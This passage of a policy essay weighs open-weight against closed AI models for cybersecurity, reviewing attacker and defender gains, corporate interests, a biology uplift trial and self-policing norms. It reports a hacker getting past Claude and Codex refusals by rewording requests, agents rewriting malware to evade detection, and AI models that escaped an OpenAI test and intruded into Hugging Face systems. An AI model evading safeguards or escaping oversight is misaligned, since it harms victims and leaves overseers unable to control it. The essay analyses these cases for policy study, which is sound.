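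Access is also all or nothing in the basic version, whereas real access comes in degrees. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it, so many people who can download the model cannot use it. This reduces the danger from opportunists, but also the benefit to small defenders. Commey tested a version with delays between publication and use. With his other values at their baseline, immediate release with guardrails beat a head start for selected defenders only if defenders in general began using the model before sophisticated adversaries did.

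Commey also assumes that attackers cannot learn from tools that defenders develop and that the selected defenders never leak the AI model. These assumptions may make openness and early access look better than they are.

### Attack and defence

The value of q for each side depends on the offence–defence balance. In land warfare, a common rule of thumb is that an invader needs three times as many soldiers as the defender. Many specialists believe that hacking favours the attacker, but they have argued about it for decades. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments for each side, considered how AI might change them, and concluded that there is no single answer.

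Attackers choose the target and the moment, and one success may be enough. But an intruder usually has to get past several defences, and a mistake at any of them can reveal the attack. Defenders can use a large AI model to scan a gigabyte of their own software for flaws, while an intruder who copied that much out of the network would risk detection. Defenders lose this advantage with open-source software, which attackers can study on their own machines.

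The security researcher Joshua Saxe thinks the balance can favour defenders. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), he argues that defenders far outnumber attackers, own far more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. He adds that a skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organisation it chooses. If so, AI adds little to what the best attackers can achieve, while defenders, who are now losing, have a strong reason to adopt it quickly.

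R Street, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that a bank has an advantage over an attacker with the same model. The bank can scan its own source code from the inside and permanently remove flaws that the attacker could only exploit.

Most of Saxe's reasoning supports wide access to closed models. He expects serious attackers to avoid services that monitor them, so he thinks giving everyone monitored access to the best closed models would help defenders more than attackers. He concedes that stronger American open-weight models could give attackers more capability that nobody monitors. He still wants American companies to publish them, because he thinks it would be more dangerous for Western countries to run their servers with models under the indirect control of the Chinese state. Someone could reject this argument about dependence on China and still accept his reasoning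 about defenders.

The obvious reply to Saxe is that having many defenders does not help a target that none of them is defending. A model protects a clinic only if someone runs it on the clinic's systems, understands the results and installs the fixes. An attacker can search thousands of organisations for one where nobody has done so. If AI makes both sides much more capable, a clinic that has not adopted it still has its old defences against better attackers, even if defenders on average now have the advantage.

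Lohn's analysis gives this reply some support. AI may bring more defenders to each target, but it may also make it easier to become an attacker and, by speeding up programming, create more software to attack. Large companies can pay for round-the-clock security teams, while most other organisations, including much critical infrastructure, have weaker protection. But Lohn thinks these less protected organisations would benefit most if expert-level AI became reliable and widely available. A small company might even become harder to break into than a large one, because it has fewer systems to protect.

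Restricting access also leaves protection unequal. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave defenders early use of Mythos, began with 50 organisations and later grew to 200. R Street objects that the places went mainly to large, well-known companies, while smaller defenders waited and attackers could use open models. It cites a test by Aisle, a company that fixes security flaws, in which all eight cheap open-weight models detected the best-known flaw that Mythos had found in the FreeBSD operating system. However, Aisle gave the models the relevant code, which made the task much easier than searching an entire operating system for the flaw.

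So small defenders may lose under both policies, unless someone also helps them use the tools. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites early polling in which a growing share of experts thought AI might favour attackers at first.

The balance may be much worse in biology. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights, Dario Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily bought materials. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid vaccines. Saxe's argument does not apply here, because biology has no equivalent of checking the code before release. Amodei does not claim to know the balance for every capability, and wants developers to test for it before they publish a model.

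### People who need a model that no one can switch off

Some people other than opportunists also have no other route to a capable model. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an essay for the *Journal of Democracy*, Gladstein (2026) argues that open-weight models are critical for dissidents, journalists and election monitors under authoritarian governments. He has spent two years helping the Human Rights Foundation train such groups to use AI.

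Gladstein's main concern is privacy. When an activist plans a protest with a closed model, the company that runs it can read the plan, a government can demand the records, and a spy or disloyal employee can steal them. Nobody can watch or disconnect a model that runs on the activist's own computer. Billions of people also lack the card from a trusted bank that closed services generally require. Gladstein has seen activists use AI to build apps for the families of jailed dissidents and ways to communicate when the internet goes down.

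American users can lose access too. R Street describes a US government decision in mid-2026 to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. In practice, the decision shut out every user, including the defenders who were relying on the models.

In Commey's terms, the secret police find substitutes at a high rate, while the dissident's rate is close to zero. Withholding a model therefore has little effect on the police but takes nearly all of q from the dissident. This is a strong argument, but the formula gives the same result for an opportunist who wants to rob a hospital. A policy that keeps a model from people without money or connections keeps it from both the dissident and the opportunist.

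The two may need different capabilities, though. An activist planning a protest or writing an app does not need a model that can break into a secure network, so one well behind the frontier could often be enough. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, so his disagreement with Gladstein is mostly about the most capable models. It would widen if activists came to need those models to protect themselves from state hackers.

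Gladstein acknowledges that local models small enough to fit on a phone are too weak to run the AI assistants he recommends. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. A Chinese dissident who downloads one depends on a company that answers to the government she opposes, although she can at least run and modify it in private.

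### Nvidia's interest

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, is the best-known advocate of open weights in business. *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he resigned in November 2026 and returned to the job less than two weeks later. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models. An organisation that runs an open model itself has to buy or rent hardware, so open weights give Nvidia a market beyond the few companies that dominate closed AI. Those companies also buy its chips, but relying on five customers is riskier for a chip seller than having thousands.

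Nvidia has also invested directly in openness. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Over 18 million people use the platform, and Nvidia already contributes more open models and data to it than anyone else. Huang promised that users would not need Nvidia's chips. In *Nvidia's Hugging Face deal is a bet on open models*, Kerravala (2026) takes the purchase as proof that Nvidia is no longer just a chip company. Even if users don't have to use its chips, Nvidia will be well placed to sell to them because it will own the platform.

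NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, argues that open weights increase competition, save customers from depending on a single supplier, and let defenders use models comparable to the attackers'. The signatories also warn that a few closed models would be single points of failure. They admit that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. Many of the first signatories stood to profit. Dell sells servers, Hugging Face hosts the models, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that would otherwise pay closed developers.

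But commercial interest does not explain every signature. Google and OpenAI both sell access to closed models, yet Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) lists them among the companies that signed. On the same day, Hsiao's *Jensen Huang backs open-weight AI* (2026) mentioned a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying for tighter controls.

### Anthropic's interest

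Anthropic, the most prominent company that did not sign, sells access to closed models. Fortune (2026) put its annualized revenue at $47 billion in May 2026. Good free models threaten that income as Anthropic prepares to sell shares to the public, having filed a draft prospectus with the American regulator. It also has a specific grievance against Moonshot. According to The Next Web, the White House alleges that Moonshot used the outputs of Anthropic's Fable to train Kimi K3.

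Amodei denies that Anthropic has ever wanted to ban open weights. He points out that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but wouldn't stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead calls for keeping powerful chips out of China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

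Each of these measures could still help Anthropic. Limits on chips and distillation would slow its Chinese competitors, though the chip limits would also reduce Nvidia's sales. The tests would apply to everyone, but a closed developer whose model did badly could add monitoring and release it anyway, while an open-weight developer might have to retrain the model or withhold it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds the complaint about distillation hard to accept from an industry that has faced lawsuits for training on allegedly pirated books. It also argues that Anthropic, which sells to the American government and military, objects to dangerous capability only when the wrong state has it. The firm says this may be sound American policy but is not a safety argument.

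This means that neither company's preference is a reliable guide to what would be best for everyone else, though Amodei may still be right about biology and Huang about competition. Commey explains why companies can err towards either withholding or releasing a model's weights. A closed developer keeps its subscriptions and its data on how people use the model whether or not withholding the weights makes anyone safer. An open-weight developer can win users, undercut a competitor's product or set a technical standard, while other people are harmed by misuse.

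### Other companies and states

Open-weight developers still benefit from their work. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 for eleven days before it published the weights, and many customers will keep paying someone to run the model because of its hardware requirement. Meta has acknowledged that it also benefits when other companies build on its Llama models.

Small firms gain from lower prices and a wider choice of suppliers. R Street's *Model Panic* puts GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the cost, although it trailed by more in hacking. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* warns that if open models always lag slightly behind, businesses will have to rely on a handful of companies for the best AI. The concern is also political. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a mass concentration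 of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

China gains influence when other countries build on its models. According to Just Security, these models are spreading despite American limits on chip exports and are far harder to contain than physical supply chains. Those limits may slow the training of the next Chinese model, but they cannot stop a company from publishing one it has already trained. The Chinese government regulates AI services offered to the public at home but cannot recall copies abroad.

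The United States has mixed interests. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that domestic rules penalising open weights would favour American developers of closed models and give other countries the lead in open ones. Hedlin wants the government to make safer American open-weight models a national priority. But any model that American companies publish for America's allies is also available to its opponents, so a release that strengthens defence at home can speed up the search for substitutes elsewhere.

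### The advantage of ignoring restraint

Voluntary restraint gives an advantage to developers who ignore it. This was Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause even if other developers did not. Rules that bound every developer would remove that advantage, but Amodei accepts that mandatory tests would work only if they were global, which would require China's agreement. Saxe doubts that the United States and China could coordinate well enough to stop AI capabilities from spreading.

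Restraint has the same effect among users. A criminal group will steal weights or open accounts under false names to get a better model, but a hospital's security team will not. Commey does not say how much each route contributes to his rates, but as an illustration, both groups might find substitutes through lawful releases at a rate of 0.70 a year, with theft and fraud adding 0.25 for the criminals. The criminals' total would then equal his baseline of 0.95. After a year in which the developer withholds its model, the criminals would have a 61% chance of having a substitute and the hospital would have a 50% chance, entirely because the hospital does not use theft or fraud.

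## Who has gained so far?

Nobody has measured the harm that Commey's opportunists would do, but attackers leave records of how they use AI. Developers can read the requests of users they ban, and careless hackers sometimes expose their chat logs on the internet. Most of this evidence is about hacking. For fraud, blackmail and similar crimes, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is still little systematic data on how common or severe the harm is.

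### Do novices or experts gain more?

Schneier's argument suggests that AI should matter most to unskilled people, because skilled people could already do harm. The findings of two investigations from mid-2026 seem to conflict on this point.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic, their employer, had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each person's requests to Claude against a standard catalogue of attack techniques and gave the person a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds together the threat the person seems to pose, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

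Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Guru and colleagues took skill out of the risk score, so that they were not comparing it with itself, and found a correlation of 0.28 between skill and the rest of the score. Differences in skill therefore account for only about 8% of the differences in risk. The number of techniques a person used was an equally poor guide, with a correlation of 0.27. The median was 16 techniques in both halves of the year. The riskiest people differed from the rest in using Claude inside networks they had already broken into, and not only to prepare. Only 54 of the 832 people used it to move from machine to machine within a victim's network, and they averaged 56 points, against 47 for the whole group.

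Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, concluded that a hacker's existing skill largely determines what they get out of AI. Its researchers collected chat logs and project files that hackers had exposed by mistake. Novices could get a working tool out of a model but struggled to improve it. One novice with little programming knowledge had a model write software for flooding websites with traffic. The model wrote the basic tool without objecting, but the novice then had to argue with it over each repair. Experienced hackers built systems that ran whole break-ins unattended, or that found large numbers of new flaws to report or sell.

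A French-speaking hacker with modest programming skill fell between these extremes. The hacker used AI to turn public research on a known flaw into an automated system for stealing passwords and other credentials. The target list had 9,180 servers, and the recovered files contained data from 54 of them, or about 0.6%.

Neither sample represents hackers in general. Guru and colleagues studied only Claude users who had been caught and whose accounts had enough detail to classify. Cisco Talos saw only people careless enough to leave their logs in public. Both samples probably missed the most careful experts. Cisco Talos also describes selected cases without counting how often skill made a difference, so its finding can't be compared numerically with the correlation of 0.28.

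The measures differ even more than the samples. Cisco Talos judged how well people's projects worked. Guru and colleagues scored how worrying each person's use of Claude was, and designed the score so that it could be high without evidence of a successful attack. Part of the score also rises with the model's contribution, so a novice who has Claude do everything may score higher on that part than an expert who needs little help. This would weaken the measured link between skill and risk even if the expert did far more damage.

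So the findings do not conflict. Novices now attempt some of the same things as experts, but experts still get further. Which group gains more depends on the comparison. If AI lets a novice who could not break into any company break into 5, and lets an expert who could break into 20 break into 60, the expert gains 40 break-ins and the novice only 5. But the novice has gone from harmless to dangerous, and if there are more than eight such novices for each expert, novices add more break-ins in total. Neither team measured uplift in this sense, because neither knew what the same people would have managed without AI.

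The rise from 33% to 56% is also hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of it. Anthropic released stronger models during the year too, which could have raised the scores of people who were no more skilled or ambitious than before. Requests did shift modestly towards live attacks, and more people of low or middling skill asked for help inside a victim's network. Attempts to list the accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9%, and phishing fell by 8.6%.

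Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) claims that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers." Its evidence includes the case of a politically motivated hacker who used stolen access keys to attack several victims. Anthropic thinks such a campaign would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. But the company chose the most notable cases from eight months of investigations and warns that they are not typical of misuse. The cases are good evidence that some individuals can now carry out such attacks, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many can.

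### Two campaigns by lone hackers

The clearest case of a novice gaining ability is a hacker who ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two AI programming tools, on a server he had broken into. The server's owner found his files and gave them to researchers at the security firm OALABS, who recovered logs of more than 1,000 sessions. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, he typically gave vague orders and left Claude to work out what to do. The logs recorded break-ins at 14 or more companies. Across the sessions, Claude flagged a policy violation nine times and Codex once, and he usually got what he wanted by rewording the request.

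The logs contain no sign that he made any money. He was easy to identify because he had asked Claude to edit his CV, which included his full name and location. AI enabled him to break in, but he still lacked the experience to profit from it or hide his identity.

The second campaign was much larger. In October 2026 Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found about two dozen exposed copies of Cairn, an open-source platform for running AI agents, and could watch hackers using them for attacks. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the most active hacker, a Chinese speaker whose agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and succeeded at more than 100 companies. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. A successful break-in typically took the agents about 23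 hours. Fagerland estimated that the whole campaign cost roughly $5,000, or about $50 for each success.

At that price, an attacker can afford to fail eleven times out of twelve. A human team would have to choose its targets more carefully, because each attempt would take a skilled person a day. The campaign is weaker evidence about novices, because nobody knows how skilled the hacker was. The instructions outlined preferred tactics, which suggests some experience.

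The extent of the damage is also unclear, because Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. The farm equipment maker Deere found no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and the appliance company SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support information. But another hacker whom Fagerland watched stole a large amount of credit card data.

Cairn's author wrote that they did not intend the platform for hacking or other harmful use. The statement set a norm for using the tool, but it had no effect on someone who had already downloaded it.

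### Attackers mostly use closed models

The novice's break-ins did not depend on open weights, since neither Claude nor Codex has them. The October campaign seems to have used both Claude Code and DeepSeek, whose models are open-weight. The hackers in Cisco Talos's logs also used mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). In Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, Aaron Walton of the security company Expel says that open models still take considerable expertise and computing power to run. So for now, the least skilled people are the most likely to need a closed model.

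Developers had less control over access than it might seem. The novice used copies of Claude he had stolen from other people, and some of the hackers in Cisco Talos's logs seem to have used accounts stolen from companies. Banning a stolen account also cuts off its rightful owner, and the thief can switch to another.

Still, the comparison is biased towards closed models, since a developer can report only on misuse of its own service. Anthropic could find and ban 832 accounts because it could see their activity. If the same people had run downloaded models, no developer would have had a record. Open or modified models also matter as a fallback when another model refuses. Cisco Talos watched one hacker give up on a model that kept refusing and switch to an uncensored one, which did the work.

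### How many attacks have used AI?

The security writer Daniel Miessler runs *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of cyberattacks in which attackers used AI or credible evidence suggests they did. It had 289 entries by 17 November 2026. In most of them, AI assisted a human, for instance by writing messages or imitating a voice. In 92, AI carried out some or all of the attack itself.

| Year | Reported attacks | AI carried out attack work | Share |
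|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026 (to 17 November) | 177 | 79 | 45% |

These counts cover only published reports, so they omit attacks that nobody noticed or wrote about. The total can also grow because more security companies are looking for AI or have learned that such stories attract customers. Only 57 entries were reported by two or more independent publishers. Miessler grades the evidence of AI use as confirmed in 146 cases, strong in 110 and suspected in 33.

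The share in the last column is somewhat better evidence than the totals, because a general increase in reporting would raise both numbers it compares. But journalists and security companies may prefer to write about attacks that AI ran on its own, which would inflate the share too. The list also doesn't measure harm, since a failed attempt to imitate a chief executive's voice and a campaign against many companies each count as one entry.

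Miessler (2026), *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, also lists 154 open-source tools that let AI models carry out attacks. Investigators have seen 14 of them in real attacks, used by 26 groups, and Miessler ties seven to confirmed breaches. He expects to have missed some cases, but these low counts still suggest that most of the tools have yet to do much damage.

### What defenders have found and fixed

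Nobody keeps an equivalent list of attacks that AI prevented. The nearest substitute is the number of flaws that defenders have found and fixed. Schneier's May 2026 essay *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* reports that Mozilla used Claude Mythos to find 271 flaws in Firefox and has since fixed them all. Attackers can't use those flaws against anyone who has installed the fixed version.

The figure still overstates how much safer Firefox users are, because attackers might never have found many of the 271 flaws. It also comes from an experienced organisation with early access to one of the best closed models. Schneier warns that many systems are never repaired, some cannot be, and finding and exploiting a flaw seems easier than finding and fixing one. He expects more danger in the short term, then an advantage for defenders as AI becomes a normal part of writing software.

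Z.ai's total of more than 2,400 discovered flaws is harder to count as a gain, because defenders benefit only after the software's maintainers have been told about a flaw and have fixed it. Until then, anyone who steals the list can use it to attack the software. It would be more useful to know how many of the flaws Z.ai has disclosed and how many the maintainers have fixed.

Discoveries can even be a burden, because someone has to read every report. In Cisco Talos's logs, one researcher, apparently working with permission, used AI to document more than 40 possible flaws in a company's systems, with evidence for each. But unskilled people also used models to write reports in the hope of a reward, and they would be unable to answer questions about what they had sent. Skill therefore seems to matter for defence much as it does for attack.

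Defenders can also lose a closed model's help when they most need it, as Hugging Face's investigators did before they turned to GLM-5.2. The intruders were AI models that had escaped from an OpenAI test, so this was not misuse by a person, but the investigators would have had the same problem with a human intruder.

This is one incident, but the problem is wider because security professionals make the same requests as attackers and give the same reasons. The researchers who studied the novice's sessions therefore think broader refusals would hurt defenders more than attackers, who can turn to older or less restrictive models. Anthropic has tried to address this with a programme, described by Guru and colleagues, that lets verified defenders keep using Claude for work its filters would otherwise block. If verification is quick and open to small organisations, defenders will need open models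 less, though verification arranged during a break-in may come too late.

### The race to repair PHP

In October 2026 defenders and attackers competed over two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. The flaws had gone unrepaired for years and could let a stranger take control of a server. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI said frontier AI had found them before attackers did.

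But attackers made their first attempts on 17 October, four days before PHP's maintainers released the fix, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, also by Arghire, adds that several security companies saw attempts before the release and that working demonstrations of the attack were already appearing.

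The release of the fix on 21 October started a second race. Attackers can use a fix to locate the flaw, and AI has made it easier to turn a fix into a working attack, as Ament and colleagues showed with Firefox. Large-scale attacks began soon after the release, while many servers were still running outdated versions of PHP. Kerner (2026), in *PHP2Shell explained*, describes a worldwide rush to install the fix. Some operators, including government agencies and news organisations, took their websites offline while they prepared. Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, points out that these closures were precautions and did not mean that anyone had hacked the sites. It also reports that AI helped researchers turn the flaws into working attacks and helped defenders test the repairs.

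By late October, Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* (2026) reported that attackers were using the flaws. But attempts are much easier to count than successes. SC Media UK reported that attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but that no mass exploitation was known as of 26 October.

Defenders seem to have done fairly well, despite a frantic week, but only people who installed the fix benefited. Anyone still running an old version on their server may be worse off than before AI found the flaws, because attackers now know about them. Lohn described this kind of unequal protection, and in PHP's case it came from a discovery by defenders.

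### Does AI help novices in a biology laboratory?

Hacking is done on computers, so an AI agent can do the work itself. Making a biological weapon also takes work by hand, so the results from hacking may not carry over. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. A randomised trial has since tested part of this concern.

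*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus that scientists use to carry genes. Nobody gave the participants instructions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

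Four of the people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of those without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

Too few people in either group succeeded to establish that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had expected completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the low rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

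The AI group showed signs of a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After the trial, they pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups nevertheless rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because much laboratory technique is easier to copy from a video than from a written answer.

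Novices gained far more on biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve by reading, reasoning and writing code. With AI, their answers were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone. Four of the tests also had results from experts using only the internet, and the novices with AI beat those experts on three. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices hindered the models or did not know what to ask.

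Both teams used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models does not explain why their results differed. The results probably differed because the laboratory work required more than knowing what to do. In biology, at least with these models, Schneier's claim that AI supplies ability without skill held for knowledge but mostly not for practical work.

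By December 2026 those models were more than a year old. If open models are only a few months behind in biology, as is roughly the case elsewhere, anyone with the hardware can now download one at least as good as those in the trial. Newer models may also give better help with the DNA work, where the older ones often recommended the wrong materials. But Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. They tested only novices, and suggest that experts may get more from AI because they can recognise a wrong answer. The trial therefore offers little reassurance about someone like the trained biologist who ran Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programme.

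### Gains by type of actor

Experienced criminals have gained most clearly, by using AI to do more of what they were already doing. Anthropic's September report describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. One of them broke into a software provider and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. In a related theft, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting access tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Unlike the novice with 14 break-ins, these criminals already knew what stolen data was worth and how to put pressure on a victim.

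State agencies have become faster and need fewer staff. Anthropic describes a group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and whose methods and choice of targets fit Russian espionage. When security software detected one of the group's malicious programs, AI agents rewrote the program until the software no longer detected it. The group's human operators mostly adjusted the process. Such agencies could spy on foreign governments long before AI, so AI has probably added less to their abilities than the results suggest. But some states have also used Claude to build systems for identifying and watching dissidents, the people Gladstein hopes open models will protect.

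Novices can now break into real companies, a large change from before, but there is little sign that many have profited. An attacker may earn nothing and still destroy a victim's data. In a ransomware attack that Axios calls JadePuffer, a lone hacker had AI agents lock up a victim's data and demand money. The model may have invented the payment address, and the agents locked the data in a way that nobody could undo.

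Among defenders, the gains have gone mainly to organisations with the staff to act on what AI finds, such as Mozilla and the website operators who installed the PHP fix within days. Small organisations that run old software have gained least. They face more attackers than before, and a successful attempt costs the attacker perhaps $50. Flaws that other defenders find and publish also endanger them until they install the fixes.

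## When can a norm hold without law?

Cairn's author told users that the platform was not for hacking, but one of them used it to break into more than 100 companies. Other norms have worked far better. Researchers have studied how some groups of ranchers, fishers, diamond traders and chefs have kept order among themselves for years with little help from the courts.

### Groups that police themselves

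In the early 1980s the American legal scholar Robert Ellickson went to Shasta County, in rural northern California, to find out whether the law affected how neighbours dealt with stray cattle. In some parts of the county, a rancher had to pay for any damage his cattle did on a neighbour's land. In others, he generally owed nothing for accidental damage on unfenced land. Ellickson reports in *Of Coase and Cattle* (1986) that this difference hardly mattered. Nearly everyone believed that owners should keep their animals off other people's land, regardless of the law.

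A neighbour who found a stray would phone the owner, who was expected to fetch it quickly, apologise and say thank you. People put up with small losses and kept a rough mental account of who owed whom. One man who lost several tons of hay to another's cattle turned down an offer of replacement hay, partly because he preferred to have the other man owe him. If a rancher kept letting his cattle stray, his neighbours gossiped about him. If gossip failed, they might threaten to kill the animals, and two people had shot some. This was a crime, but the authorities sometimes tolerated it. When one rancher told an official that he wanted to castrate a trespassing bull, the official promised to ignore it. In most years, nobody in the county sued over stray livestock.

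Reputation mattered because the neighbours also needed one another for water, fence repairs and the volunteer fire department, and expected that to continue for years.

The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied groups that share a resource, such as a fishery or an irrigation canal. Each user gains by taking more than their share, but if everyone does so, they ruin the resource. The ecologist Garrett Hardin described this problem in 1968, and many people concluded that only governments could solve it. Ostrom and her colleagues found many groups that had solved it themselves. Of 44 groups of coastal fishers, 33 had informal rules about who could fish in a particular place and how. Of 25 farmer-run irrigation systems, 18 performed well, a higher share than among government-run systems.

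In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom listed features of the groups that had lasted, which she called design principles. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are. The rules suit local conditions, and most of the people they affect have a say in changing them. The users, or monitors who answer to them, check how much each person takes. Penalties for breaking a rule start small and grow with repeated breaches. The group can settle disputes quickly and cheaply, and the government recognises its right to make rules. If the resource is part of a larger system, the group works within a larger organisation. More than 100 later studies tested these principles, and about two-thirds supported them.

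Diamond traders face larger temptations. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein, 1992) describes the New York Diamond Dealers Club, whose 2,000 members can make a binding deal with a handshake and a few customary words. They must take disputes with each other to the club's arbitrators. The club receives about 150 complaints a year, and the parties settle most of them before a hearing. If a member ignores a ruling for ten working days, the club posts his photograph in its rooms and informs the other diamond exchanges in a worldwide federation. It can also suspend or expel him. A dealer depends on others in the trade for stones and credit, so this publicity can put him out of business almost at once.

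French chefs have no such club. Recipes rarely qualify for a patent, and copyright does not cover their ingredients and method. Fauchart and von Hippel interviewed ten accomplished chefs for *Norms-Based Intellectual Property Systems* and identified three norms. A chef should not copy a colleague's recipe exactly, pass on a colleague's secret without permission, or present a colleague's recipe as his own. Chefs punish offenders by gossiping about them and refusing to share information with them.

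Fauchart and von Hippel also sent a questionnaire to 485 chefs and received 94 usable replies. The chefs were more willing to share information with colleagues they expected to respect the norms. The difference was statistically significant for the norms on copying and giving credit, but fell just short of significance for the norm on keeping secrets. The survey cannot show how much copying the norms prevent, and a chef who keeps a secret from a likely copier may only be protecting himself. Still, the sanction can work quickly. In 2006 members of an internet food forum noticed from photographs on a Melbourne chef's website that he had reproduced dishes from leading American restaurants. Within two weeks newspapers had reported the story and he had written to apologise to the chefs he had copied.

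### The condition these groups meet

In each group, someone is likely to notice a breach, other members are willing to punish it, and the offender loses something hard to replace. A simple model of repeated dealings combines these conditions.

Let b be what membership is worth to a person in each period, such as a year's profit from trading. People usually value future benefits less than present ones, so let a benefit in the next period count for δ times as much as the same benefit now, where δ is between 0 and 1. An impatient person, or one who expects to leave soon, has a low δ. From the next period onwards, continued membership is worth

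δb + δ²b + δ³b + … = δb/(1−δ)

Suppose that the other members detect a breach with probability d, and that they then exclude the offender for good. A person who cares only about their own gain will resist the temptation when the gain from the breach is at most

d × δb/(1−δ)

If membership is worth 10 per period (b = 10) and the discount factor δ is 0.9, future membership is worth 90. When the chance of detection is one half, the threat of exclusion deters breaches that gain up to 45. When the chance is 2%, it deters only breaches that gain up to 1.8, less than a fifth of the value of one period's membership.

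Bernstein describes much the same quantity for diamond dealers. A dealer in effect posts a bond equal to the future profits he would lose by cheating, minus whatever he could recoup elsewhere. So b should measure only what the person could not get outside the group.

The model assumes that members will punish offenders, although punishment uses up time and goodwill and each member would prefer to leave it to someone else. In all four groups, the victim of a breach is usually another member, who has a reason to act. Fauchart and von Hippel also cite game theory research suggesting that a norm is stable only if people who were not hurt must help punish the offender or face punishment themselves.

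### Where these groups stop relying on reputation

The diamond traders seem to understand the limits of their system. A broker could easily understate a buyer's offer to the seller and keep the difference, and the seller would have little chance of finding out. Traders therefore seal the stone in an envelope with the offer written on it, and the buyer signs across the seal. They use this small piece of what Lessig calls architecture where d is low. They usually sell the largest stones at public auction, partly because the gain from cheating once on one could exceed the value of a dealer's reputation.

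In Shasta County, the norm failed against a rancher whom Ellickson calls Frank Ellis. He had lived there for about ten years and let his large herds roam over other people's land. His neighbours' gossip did not bother him. They then complained to the county cattlemen's association, expecting him to at least care what other big ranchers thought, but he didn't. In the formula, his b was close to zero, so it didn't matter that everybody knew what he was doing. One neighbour eventually sued him and settled for $400, which Ellis's insurance company paid.

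Another drawback of exclusion is that it works only once. An expelled dealer has nothing more to lose by fighting the club in court, which is one reason the club prefers to suspend people.

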